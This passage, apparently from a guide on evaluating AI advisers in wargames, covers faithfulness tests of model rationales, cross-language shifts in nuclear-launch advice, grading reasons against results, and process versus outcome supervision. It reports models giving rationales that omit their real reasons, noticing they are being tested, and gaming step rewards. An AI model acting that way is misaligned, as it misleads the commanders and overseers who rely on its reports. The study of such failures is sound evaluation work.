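| Play continues past turn 8 | 5 of 20 | 0 percent |

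The rationale was unfaithful because the advice depended heavily on this being the last turn, which the rationale never mentioned. The adviser was sensible to change its advice, since a commander with more turns to play should keep some ships back. Its fault was telling the staff that the move rested on Red's weakness. Claim 4, "We won't need the reserve later", comes closest to the real reason. If the adviser had told the clerk that it meant "because the game ends", a fair grader might call the rationale incomplete rather than unfaithful.

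A simplified version of Matton and colleagues' score measures influence by the drop in recommendations. For these four changes, the correlation between that drop and the citation rate is −0.82. Four factors are too few for a reliable correlation, but the negative sign fits the table, where the adviser mostly cited the factors that affected its recommendations least.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the drops from 18 to 17 and 16 could easily be due to chance. A gap as wide as 18 to 12 would arise by chance about one time in 15, so the test of the commander's preference needs more runs before anyone concludes that the adviser is flattering the commander. A gap as wide as 18 to 5 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The evaluator should also reword the prompt without changing any facts. If that alone moves the count from 18 to 12, the same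 drop in the test of the commander's preference is not evidence of flattery.

The edits also have to keep the briefing consistent. If it gives Red's strength in three places, all three have to change, or the adviser will be responding to a contradiction. Changing one fact can require changing others. Two extra squadrons, for example, would need fuel and a port, and the adviser may detect that the briefing mentions neither.

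### When several reasons are each enough

Changing one fact at a time can also make an honest rationale look unfaithful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies how language models explain refusals by rule-based systems. In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets over the $100,000 limit. The family also owned a suitable home, which was enough to disqualify it. The model correctly cited the assets, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be refused again. A tester who changed only the assets would see the same refusal and might wrongly conclude that the assets had played no part.

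In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V examined, when a refusal had two or more reasons, fixing any one of them alone would not have reversed it in at least 95 percent of cases. The models were explaining decisions made by fixed rules rather than their own choices, but an adviser can also have several reasons that are each enough to justify its advice.

Suppose the blockade adviser still recommends sending the whole reserve when the evaluator either gives Red four squadrons or extends play past turn 8. The adviser may have two reasons for considering the port safe, each sufficient on its own: Red is too weak to attack it later, and the game has no later turns. The evaluator can test this by making both changes at once. If the advice changes only then, Red's weakness was a real reason, although the rationale left out the other one.

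Testing every pair soon becomes a lot of work, since ten facts make 45 pairs. It is enough to test pairs of facts that could plausibly stand in for each other. An officer who knows the problem can usually pick these out in a few minutes.

### Does the rationale help predict the next recommendation?

A staff reads rationales partly to learn what the adviser would recommend in a slightly different situation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure faithfulness by how much an explanation helps predict a model's answers in such situations. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each answer.

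Mayne and colleagues then took a similar case from the same dataset, differing in no more than two features. Five other models acted as observers and predicted what the first model would answer in the new case, once without seeing its explanation and once after seeing it. The full test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The measure, which they call normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

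gain = (accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For an adviser, the evaluator could write 20 altered versions of turn 8 and ask an observer to predict the recommendation in each. Suppose that the observer gets 12 right without the rationale and 16 with it:

gain = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

The rationale has removed half of the observer's errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 that the rationale was no help, and a negative gain that it made the observer's predictions worse. The gain depends on the observer's starting accuracy. An observer who improves from 15 right to 19 also gets four more cases right, but scores 0.8. When comparing two advisers, the evaluator should therefore report the raw accuracies as well.

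Twenty cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from. Even if officers corrected four predictions after seeing the rationale and changed none from right to wrong, a useless rationale would produce a result that good by chance one time in 16. Comparing two groups of officers, one with the rationale and one without, is also better because someone who predicts the same case twice may improve just by thinking about it for longer.

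In Mayne and colleagues' test, every model's explanations helped observers make better predictions, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates of highly misleading explanations.

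GPT-5.2 produced one of these when it had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Across all the models, the gain was only 6 percent on moral dilemmas like this one, compared with 43 percent on diagnosing diabetes. Advice about escalation is probably more like the dilemmas.

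A positive gain doesn't show that a model was reporting its own reasons, because any sensible argument for the same answer may help an observer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from another family, such as Claude 4.5 or Gemini 3, had written for the same answer. The average gain was 30 to 36 percent with a model's own explanations and 28 to 33 percent with the replacements. A model's knowledge of itself therefore seems to add only 2 to 4 percentage points to the gain.

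An evaluator can make the same comparison by asking a staff officer to write a rationale for the adviser's recommendation. If the officer's rationale helps observers as much as the adviser's does, the staff have no evidence that the adviser's account reveals any more about how it chose. Both rationales may still help observers anticipate the adviser's next move.

### Changing only the language

Things other than the facts in the briefing, such as the language of the prompt, can also influence the advice. In the nuclear-crisis study of August 2026, Touchent also gave the nine models the same prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it did so in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese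 ones.

The effect of language varied between models. When the country was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended a launch in 53 percent of runs in English and 13 percent in Japanese, but in every run in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the translations, so subtle differences in wording may explain part of the effect. They can't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet recommended a launch less often when told to reason in Japanese, even with the rest of the prompt in English.

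The stated reasons changed along with the advice. One English rationale from Claude Sonnet was that it was the final round, the enemy couldn't retaliate, and a launch would remove all uncertainty. A Japanese one was that there was no reason to accept the moral harm. In the winning version, moral vocabulary appeared in 80 percent of Sonnet's Japanese runs and 43 percent of its English ones. Touchent didn't count how often the rationales mentioned the language, but none of the quoted ones from Claude Sonnet and Opus mentions it.

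These reasons may still have driven the advice. Reasoning in Japanese may make moral considerations more prominent, and those considerations may then determine the choice. In that case the rationale omits only what prompted it, much as an officer wouldn't cite the staff college where they learned to think that way. But there is reason for doubt, because Touchent's prompt asked for the action level before the reasoning, so the models wrote their reasons after stating their choice. Some of them may have done hidden reasoning beforehand.

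Either way, the English rationale would mislead a commander, because it attributes the launch to the military position when the same position led to the opposite advice in another language. If an allied staff will use an adviser in several languages, the evaluator should run the saved prompts in all of them and compare the recommendations before comparing the reasons. The English rationale also shows that a model can openly cite the final round, which the blockade adviser did not do.

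### Can a reasoning trace be an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text alone doesn't explain a model's answer. They count an explanation as faithful only if the answer depends on its steps, it includes every critical cause, and its reasoning meets proper standards such as logic. In one of their examples of an unfaithful explanation, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but the explanation it gave when asked was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

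Barez and colleagues think such failures are likely because of how these models work. A model processes a problem along many routes at once, while a written explanation follows only one. If someone deletes a step from the text, the model may still reach the same answer by another route, in which case the step was never essential. They also examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that about 22 percent relied on the text as an account of the model's real computation. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of the 35 did.

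Mayne and colleagues reply that explanations which improve predictions shouldn't be discarded. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles make them sound, and Noah Siegel co-wrote both papers. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning text is useful for communicating with people and for monitoring models, and Mayne and colleagues accept that many explanations are unfaithful.

The case against reasoning text shows that a convincing trace is not, on its own, evidence that its reasons produced the answer, though any particular trace may still be accurate. The prediction results show that explanations carry useful information on average, at least for simple choices between two answers. A commander can't use those results to tell whether the rationale on the screen is one of the 5 to 15 percent that would mislead every observer.

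Defenders of reasoning text also point out that a model may need to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem at all, in which case the text is part of the process that produces the answer. The weaker probe results on logic puzzles support this. Barez and colleagues allow for it too, but want researchers to check it task by task, because a model's text could help produce its answer to one question and have no effect on its answer to the next. Where the software allows it, an evaluator can make a rough check by deleting or altering a step in the trace and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

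People misreport their motives too, but there are reasons to hold an AI adviser to a higher standard. Barez and colleagues argue that in critical work, people's accounts can be compared with documents and other direct evidence. They add that training may teach a model to conceal its real objectives, whether or not anyone intends it. In an exercise, an evaluator can also return an AI adviser to the start of turn 8 with no memory of what happened, and do so 20 times in an afternoon, which is impossible with a human commander. With this better test available, evaluators have little excuse for relying on the adviser's word.

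### What a passed test leaves open

If an adviser cites Red's strength and changes its advice when Red's strength changes, its account is consistent, but other reasons may also have affected the advice. The evaluator learns only about the facts that someone thought to change, and few people would have thought to change the language.

Consistency inside the model doesn't prove that the stated reasons drove the advice either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, broke the internal activity of five open-weight models into separate concepts. They compared the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after writing out its reasoning. The overlap was generally high, but a high overlap made it only 8 percent more likely than usual that removing the shared concepts would have a large effect on the answer. Some concepts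 that drove the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

Most of the evidence also comes from exam questions and yes-or-no cases. These are convenient because researchers know every feature and can change it cleanly, but they poorly represent strategic advice, which has many possible answers, depends on an opponent and often has no correct solution. Touchent's crisis is the closest of these experiments to an adviser's work, but it consisted of a single move in a board game in which the enemy couldn't retaliate. Several of the other studies used models far smaller than those a military staff would choose.

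Two of the methods may become less informative as models improve. Tests with planted hints work only on models that follow the hints, and Mayne and colleagues note that models are doing so less often. Their own test covered situations in which the models had no clear incentive to misreport, but an adviser trained on grades for its rationales might have such an incentive. They also saw occasional signs that a model recognised it was being tested, so the evaluator should write the changed prompts in the same format as the ordinary ones and mix the two.

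The tests are still worth running, because they need few resources and can expose a serious fault, such as dependence on the last turn. But published faithfulness rates are a poor guide to how a particular adviser will behave in a particular exercise. Twenty runs on each of a few saved positions from that exercise are better evidence.

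## Combining the grade for reasons with the result of play

The evaluator now has a blind grade for the adviser's reasons, a set of checked claims, some evidence about what drove the advice, and the result of the game. A sponsor will usually want a single verdict from all this. The result should usually count for less in that verdict than people expect, and how much it counts should depend mainly on the number of games.

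### What a result is worth

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a side with the adviser wins 60 percent of its games, or only the 50 percent it would win anyway against an equal opponent. By the usual standard, the test should wrongly find a difference only 5 percent of the time and should detect a real 60 percent winner 80 percent of the time. The number of games needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

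The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Larger differences take far fewer games to detect, about 47 for an adviser that wins 70 percent of its games and 20 for one that wins 80 percent. Comparing an adviser that wins 60 percent with one that wins 50 percent takes about 390 games with each, because luck affects both records.

Most exercises allow only a handful of games. In a series of ten, an adviser would have to win at least nine to pass a standard statistical test of whether it wins more than half its games, and an adviser with a true win rate of 60 percent does that only about one time in 20. An evaluator who began by thinking true win rates of 50 and 60 percent equally likely should, after seeing seven wins in ten, put the chance of the higher rate at only 65 percent.

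Win rates have a reliability, just as graders' scores do. Suppose that advisers' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 50 percent. The reliability of a win rate over n games is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.24/n)

where 0.01 is the variance in true win rates and 0.24 is the variance that luck adds to one game. This gives 0.04 for one game, 0.20 for six and 0.67 for 48. Three graders whose individual reliability is 0.4 also reach 0.67, and they can do it in an afternoon. But reliable graders may be agreeing about something that doesn't help anyone win, so the evaluator also has to check that their grades predict results.

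Replays are the easiest way to make the result more informative. Blue's win rate over 200 replays of turn 8 is much better evidence than the result of a single game, though it is still evidence about the game's model of war. The evaluator should also set aside results that the adviser's orders didn't produce, such as the accidental nuclear wars in Payne's games.

### Averages and thresholds

The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average. If the grade and the result each run from 0 to 1 and count equally, an adviser with a grade of 0.3 that wins scores 0.65, while one with a grade of 0.9 that loses scores 0.45. A lucky win can therefore make up for bad reasons. The well-reasoned loss would score higher only if the result counted for less than 37.5 percent of the total.

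Lowering the weight reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide how large a victory makes up for inventing the allies' consent. A middling average also doesn't show whether the adviser reasoned well and lost or reasoned badly and won.

A threshold avoids this trade by requiring the reasons to meet a minimum standard before the result counts. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a rule of this kind from finance as a possible model for intelligence agencies. Bankers Trust developed the rule, called risk-adjusted return on capital, in the mid-1970s. Staff can earn a great deal by making money within the firm's risk limits, but someone who makes "too much money" by breaking them can lose their job.

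With a threshold, once reasons reach the minimum grade, better reasons earn no extra credit and only winning is rewarded. Tiny differences near the minimum also become decisive. If the minimum is 0.50, grades have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the graders' average has a reliability of 0.67, a rationale that deserves 0.55 will fall below the minimum more than a quarter of the time. Adding two graders for any score within about 0.10 of the minimum would prevent many of these mistakes.

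The more serious danger is that the rubric may be wrong. Tetlock and Mellers point out that people who are accountable only for results are free to find methods that no guideline mentions. An expert panel in 1981 would probably have marked down Eurisko's swarm of small, slow ships, which then won the tournament. If an adviser scores below the threshold but its move keeps winning in replays, the evaluator should ask a second panel to find out why. The cause may be an artefact of the game or a good idea that the rubric omits.

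### Credit for reasons only after a good result

Another rule gives the reasons credit only if the result is good. This has worked in training. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the rule to teach language models to answer questions by following a chain of eight links through many documents. A model can get such a question right by luck. In one example, the model named the correct nationality, Moroccan-Swedish, although it had relied on the wrong song at an earlier step.

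Lin and colleagues therefore added a rubric that measures what share of the people, places and things along the correct chain appear in the response. They divide this share by the best one among eight attempts at the same question, so that the top attempt gets 1. The score is

score = 0.7 + 0.3 × rubric, if the answer is correct

score = 0, if the answer is wrong

Wrong answers earned no rubric credit because a model could otherwise collect it by listing names from the documents without solving anything. In a test of this rule on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average score on five benchmarks was 53.3 before training. Rewarding correctness alone raised the average to 53.7. Adding rubric credit for every answer raised it to 57.1, and restricting that credit to correct answers raised it to 59.0.

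Most of the gain came from grading the reasoning at all. Restricting that credit to correct answers added 1.9 points on one small model, and Lin and colleagues ran three of the five benchmarks only once. On LongBench v2, one of the other two, giving credit to every answer did better, by 45.5 to 44.1. But they have evidence of how the restriction helps. When every answer could earn credit, the model earned a higher total reward but did worse on both the answers and the rubric, because its wrong answers were earning points too.

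The rule transfers poorly to wargames because a bad result there is much weaker evidence of bad reasoning. Lin and colleagues' questions have known answers, so a wrong answer nearly always means the model made a mistake. In a wargame, an adviser who was right about the submarines but lost the convoy to bad luck would score zero, the same as one who got everything wrong.

Suppose that adviser A earns 0.9 for its reasons and wins 60 percent of its games, while adviser B earns 0.3 and wins 50 percent. Under Lin and colleagues' formula, A averages 0.58 per game and B averages 0.40. After one game each, though, B has the higher score 20 percent of the time, and both score zero another 20 percent of the time. If the 30 percent of the score given for reasons counted whether or not the adviser won, an evaluator could tell A from B in about a third as many games.

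The rule suits the parts of an adviser's work that have a checkable answer, such as how much fuel a detour takes. It could also work for a whole move if "a good result" meant that the move beat the next best one over a few hundred replays.

### Reporting the two separately

The evaluator can also report the grade and the result separately. This keeps all the information, so a reader can see when an adviser reasoned badly and won. Separate figures don't reward any particular behavior until someone acts on them.

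When reasons and results are reported separately, somebody still has to decide whether to use the adviser, and people who know a result give it too much weight. A committee that sees "reasons 0.43, result: victory" may well approve the adviser and explain afterwards why the reasons mattered less. The committee therefore needs to write down its decision rule before play begins. A threshold is the best choice for most exercises, because it works with few games and doesn't require deciding how to weigh victories against reasons.

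### Judging people by process or by outcome

Organisations faced the same choice with people before they had AI advisers. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people have to justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for the result. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments, which mostly favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists some of the benefits. People who had to justify their process were less inclined to keep spending on something that was failing, gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly.

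Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what their evaluators considered good procedure, so the safest course was to think the problem through from several sides. Employees usually do know, so they can simply conform. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) reports an experiment testing the theory that people who know their audience's views will shift towards them, while people who don't know them will try to anticipate objections.

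*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which process accountability consistently improved judgement on simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the pieces of evidence have to be read in combination. Choosing a move in a wargame is much closer to the complex tasks.

The largest test took place in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. In 2014 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research teams, had 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. It scored some of them on accuracy alone, some on process alone, and others on an equally weighted hybrid of the two. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as including links to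 sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated the written reasons without knowing who had written them.

The project then averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages with a version of the Brier penalty that runs from 0 to 2. The outcome group's penalty was 0.28, the hybrid group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. For individual forecasters, the gap between the outcome and process groups was smaller, about 0.02, and the hybrid group did as well as the outcome group. The outcome group's advantage over the process group grew over the season.

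The people scored on process did write more persuasive reasons. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time after seeing an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9 percent for the hybrid group and 8.2 percent for the outcome group. But the changed forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from. Grading the reasons had made people better at convincing others without making their own forecasts more accurate, and a staff could easily mistake that kind of improvement in an adviser for better advice.

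This is good evidence against ignoring results, but it comes from a setting with far more results than a wargame has. The forecasters had up to 137 questions with clear answers, and those scored on accuracy heard how they had done about three times a month. They could learn from outcomes because luck largely averaged out. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. An evaluator with six games has a task closer to these. The hybrid group's results suggest keeping both the grade for reasons and the result of play, and giving the result more weight as the number of games grows.

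### Does the grade predict later results?

A grade for reasons is worth combining with the result only if it adds information. The direct test is whether advisers with higher grades do better in later games with a different scenario, different opponents and preferably different rules. If the later games are too similar, an adviser that exploits a quirk in the combat table will win both times, and a rubric that happens to reward the quirk will look accurate.

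The grades also have to add information that the earlier results don't contain. To test this, the evaluator can predict the later results twice, once from the earlier results alone and once from both the earlier results and the grades. If the second set of predictions is no more accurate, the grades may still help to find errors, but they shouldn't count towards the choice of adviser.

Noise makes this test hard to pass. Suppose the true correlation between the quality of an adviser's reasons and its ability to win is 0.6, which would be very high. With a reliability of 0.67 for the grades and 0.20 for a win rate over six games, the evaluator should expect to observe

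0.6 × √(0.67 × 0.20) = 0.22

Detecting a correlation of 0.22 takes about 160 advisers, more than anyone has. Comparing decisions instead of advisers is more practical. For each of a hundred or so recommendations from different games, the evaluator takes the blind grade and uses replays to estimate how much the recommended move raised the chance of winning compared with the next best move. About 85 recommendations are enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, if few come from the same game.

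No published study has run this test on advisers in wargames, but there is evidence from human forecasters. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score written reasons from two sets of tournaments on features such as the use of a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases. For example, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which gives some idea of how often such launches happen.

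The second feature was dialectical complexity, or how much a writer weighs competing views. The table shows how strongly each feature correlated with accuracy.

| Feature of the written reasons | 485 paid online forecasters, 2019 | Good Judgment Project, 1,948 yearly records |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

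These correlations are modest, and the highest, 0.32, accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy. Longer rationales also tended to score higher on the first two features, though both features predicted accuracy better than length did. Human ratings predicted accuracy about as well as the software did. In the accountability experiment, forecasters whose reasons were rated more useful were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27.

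The row for tentative words shows why the later games have to be different. An evaluator with only the 2019 data might have given marks for hedging, which would have been almost worthless in the other tournament. Karvetski and colleagues also correlated reasons with accuracy within the same tournament, so their results don't establish that good reasons predict success at a later, different task.

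The forecasters' own reports of their reasoning predicted accuracy less well. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, they ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. The ticks had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's reading of the text. If an adviser's form includes a question about whether it considered similar past cases, the grader should give credit only when the rationale names the cases. The blockade adviser gave an 80 percent chance that Red would hold back, but it did not mention how often forces in Red's position had done so.

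All of these writers were people, for whom looking up past cases takes effort. A language model can mention a comparison class in every rationale with almost no effort, so doing so may be a weaker sign of accuracy in an AI adviser. Evaluators need to repeat the test on their own advisers before relying on these figures.

### The verdict on turn 8

In the blockade game, the convoy arrived with the whole reserve as its escort, and Blue won. The table combines that result with the earlier findings about the adviser's rationale. All the numbers are invented. Staff officers who wrote their own rationales for the same turn averaged 0.60, and the committee set the minimum grade slightly lower, at 0.50. In the claim checks, a true claim scores 1, an unsettled one 0.5 and a false one 0.

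| Evidence | Finding | Score | Weight in the average | Minimum for the threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind grade | 9 of 21 points | 0.43 | 20% | 0.50 | No |
| Claim checks | One claim true, three unsettled outside the game, one false once play continues | 0.50 | 20% | No important claim is false outside the game | No |
| Faithfulness test | Support for the move fell from 18 runs in 20 to 5 when the game no longer ended on turn 8, which the rationale never mentioned | 0 | 10% | No major influence left out | No |
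| Result | Blue won | 1 | 50% | Counts only if the reasons pass | Not counted |
| **Verdict** | | **0.69** | **Approved (pass mark 0.60)** | | **Rejected** |

Under the weighted average, the advice is approved because of the win. If the convoy had sunk, the same reasons would have scored 0.19. Any weight above about 36 percent for the result would have led to approval, so a committee that set its weights after the game could have chosen to approve or reject the advice. Lin and colleagues' formula, applied to the blind grade and the win, gives an even higher score, 0.83.

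Under the threshold rule, the blind grade alone would be too close to the minimum to be decisive, so the evaluator would ask for more graders. The other two failures are clear, and either would be enough for rejection.

The evaluator can reject the advice on turn 8 without rejecting the adviser, because one rationale is a small sample. This rationale failed because it depended on the end of the game and the adviser didn't state that. The evaluator should look for the same fault in other saved positions before deciding whether it is a habit.

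### What to tell the commander

A commander who has to decide whether to rely on the adviser can't do much with a score of 0.69. The standards for intelligence analysis that Tetlock and Mellers quote from the 2007 version of ICD 203 are a better model for the report. They require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and include alternatives where appropriate. A report on the blockade adviser could do this in a paragraph:

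> We recommend against relying on this adviser to decide when to commit reserves in a campaign with no fixed end. It advised sending the whole reserve in 18 of 20 tests when the game was about to end, and in 5 of 20 when it was not, but it never gave the game's approaching end as a reason. When play continued after the reserve had sailed, Blue lost the port in 11 of 20 games. Nine escorts protected the convoy almost as well as twelve. Three graders who did not know the result scored the adviser's reasons 0.43, against an average of 0.60 for our own officers. Blue won the one full game, which is very weak evidence either way. We do not know whether the combat table matches real convoy losses, or whether the allies would accept the risk.

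The report opens with what the commander should do and mentions the win only near the end, along with how much weight it carries. It also gives the number of tests behind each finding, so that the commander can see that the adviser's dependence on the last turn is much better established than any conclusion that could be drawn from the win. If the graders disagreed sharply, the report should include that. The full record can go in an annex for the staff, who will need the numbered claims if they want to use the adviser for other decisions.

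## Using the grades to train or choose advisers

A supplier can use the grades to decide which version of an adviser to field, or feed them back into the adviser's training. Grading mistakes then do more harm than they would in a report, because they change the advice.

Simply choosing the best of many versions exaggerates its grade. Suppose 20 versions of an adviser have an average grade of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.67. The top version will typically score about 0.78, but some of that is luck with the graders, and a new panel would probably give it about 0.69. The supplier should have the winner graded again by new people, on new turns, before quoting a figure.

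Errors in the grades matter much more when the grades are used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same prompt many times, a person or program scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model is likely to learn whatever the graders reward by mistake. The developer also has to decide whether to reward the reasons, the wins or a mix of the two.

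### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for process-based supervision in *The spectrum* (2022), written for Ought, which works on AI tools for research. For some tasks, such as setting policy or forecasting decades ahead, results come too late to learn from. Even when results are available, a system trained on them may learn to raise the measured result without achieving what it was meant to measure. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. People have to decide whether to trust advice about a major war in much the same way, by examining the reasons for it.

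One of Ought's examples is an adviser on business decisions. A developer could train it on the company's returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges good in advance. As a compromise, the supervisor could pick several decisions that look equally good in advance, and a model that predicts long-term results could choose among them. This is close to the threshold rule for combining grades with results.

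### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

The early experiments used mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a language model on school word problems. In process-based training, the model imitated worked solutions that people had written. In outcome-based training, it wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. Human raters then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers.

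| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, with a second model picking the best of 96 attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions, with a second model picking the best of 96 attempts | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two methods produced similar numbers of right answers, but the model that trained only on answers more often reached them by bad reasoning. In one solution, it correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but gave as a reason that "there are 2 days in a day". The gap in reasoning is less certain than it looks in the table because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would be 7.9 percent if it counted only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7 percent if it counted all mistakes that at least one rater saw.

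*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process-based supervision. People marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems, and the researchers used these marks to train a model to score solutions. They trained a second scoring model only on whether the final answers were right. Each model then picked the best of 100 attempts at each question from a set of recent science and mathematics exams. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the model trained on final answers.

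Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from Uesato and colleagues' earlier result to the amount of step-level feedback, since the earlier study had fewer than 10,000 marked steps. Lightman's group tested only how well the scoring models choose between solutions, and did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result is therefore better evidence for having an adviser draft many plans and using the one with the best-graded reasons than for training an adviser on the grades.

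Marking claims about strategy on that scale would take a lot of officers' time. An officer who judged one claim a minute would need about seven working years to judge 800,000, and having three officers judge each claim would take about 21 working years in total.

### What later work found

The models in both experiments are long out of date, and developers have since had great success training on results alone. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained using fixed rules that checked only the final answer and the format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then used thousands of examples of readable reasoning to train R1.

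DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps early in the project but stopped. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, gives the reasons. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define and hard to check. DeepSeek also thought that a model trained to score steps would inevitably be exploited and need retraining. These are serious objections to rewarding an adviser's reasons too, since officers find it harder to agree on a strategic claim than mathematicians do on a line of algebra.

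R1-Zero's success is weaker evidence for the alternative, training an adviser on wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that DeepSeek did not need to grade steps because a program can check an answer in mathematics or code, and that results alone may not be enough for subjective tasks.

Later evidence from mathematics is mixed. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on the same kind of school problems with five different rewards. Rewarding only the steps gave 63.7 percent correct answers, and rewarding only the answer gave 53.8 percent. A mixture with 90 percent of the weight on steps gave 61.1 percent, but one with 10 percent on steps gave 49.3 percent, less than rewarding the answer alone.

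The reward for steps did not improve the reasoning, though. Palandye and colleagues report more valid steps in their abstract, but when they checked 45 questions, they found sound reasoning in only 22 percent of solutions from the model trained on steps, compared with 40 percent from the one trained on answers and 56 percent before any training. The reward was the share of steps that matched a reference calculation, and the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that sometimes contradicted themselves. The mixed reward with 90 percent on steps did best on this check, at 60 percent. With only 45 questions, these figures are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that rewarding an adviser's reasons will improve them.

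### Why mathematics is a poor guide to strategy

Grading a strategic claim requires expert opinion, unlike grading a step in a proof, which is either right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues accepted only markers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75 percent of a set of test questions, and gave them the correct final answer to help. Nobody can tell wargame graders whether Red would have backed down. The military planners who marked the same mission-analysis items agreed only moderately, even with a detailed rubric.

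Steps and results are also more loosely connected in strategy than in mathematics. A mistake in a proof usually makes the answer wrong, so a developer who rewards right answers indirectly rewards right steps. But an adviser in a wargame can be wrong about the submarines and still win. Uesato and colleagues expected the connection to be closer in mathematics than elsewhere, because in other fields bad behaviour can help produce a good result, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

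Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters. They trained models to check other models' work by thinking it through, marking each step, and then giving a verdict on the whole, but rewarded only the verdict. In mathematics, one small model's score for finding the first mistake still rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On tasks where an AI agent searches for information or uses software tools, the same model's score rose only from 43.7 to 49.1. The two tests use different scoring, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but Fan and colleagues also blame the looser connection, since an agent can fail by never taking a necessary action, which may leave no wrong step to find.

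Their theory gives a minimum for how much a checker's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

A is the uncertainty about the result before the checker starts reasoning, B is the uncertainty due to errors in its verdicts, and C is the uncertainty about the result that remains even when someone knows which steps were right. All three are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

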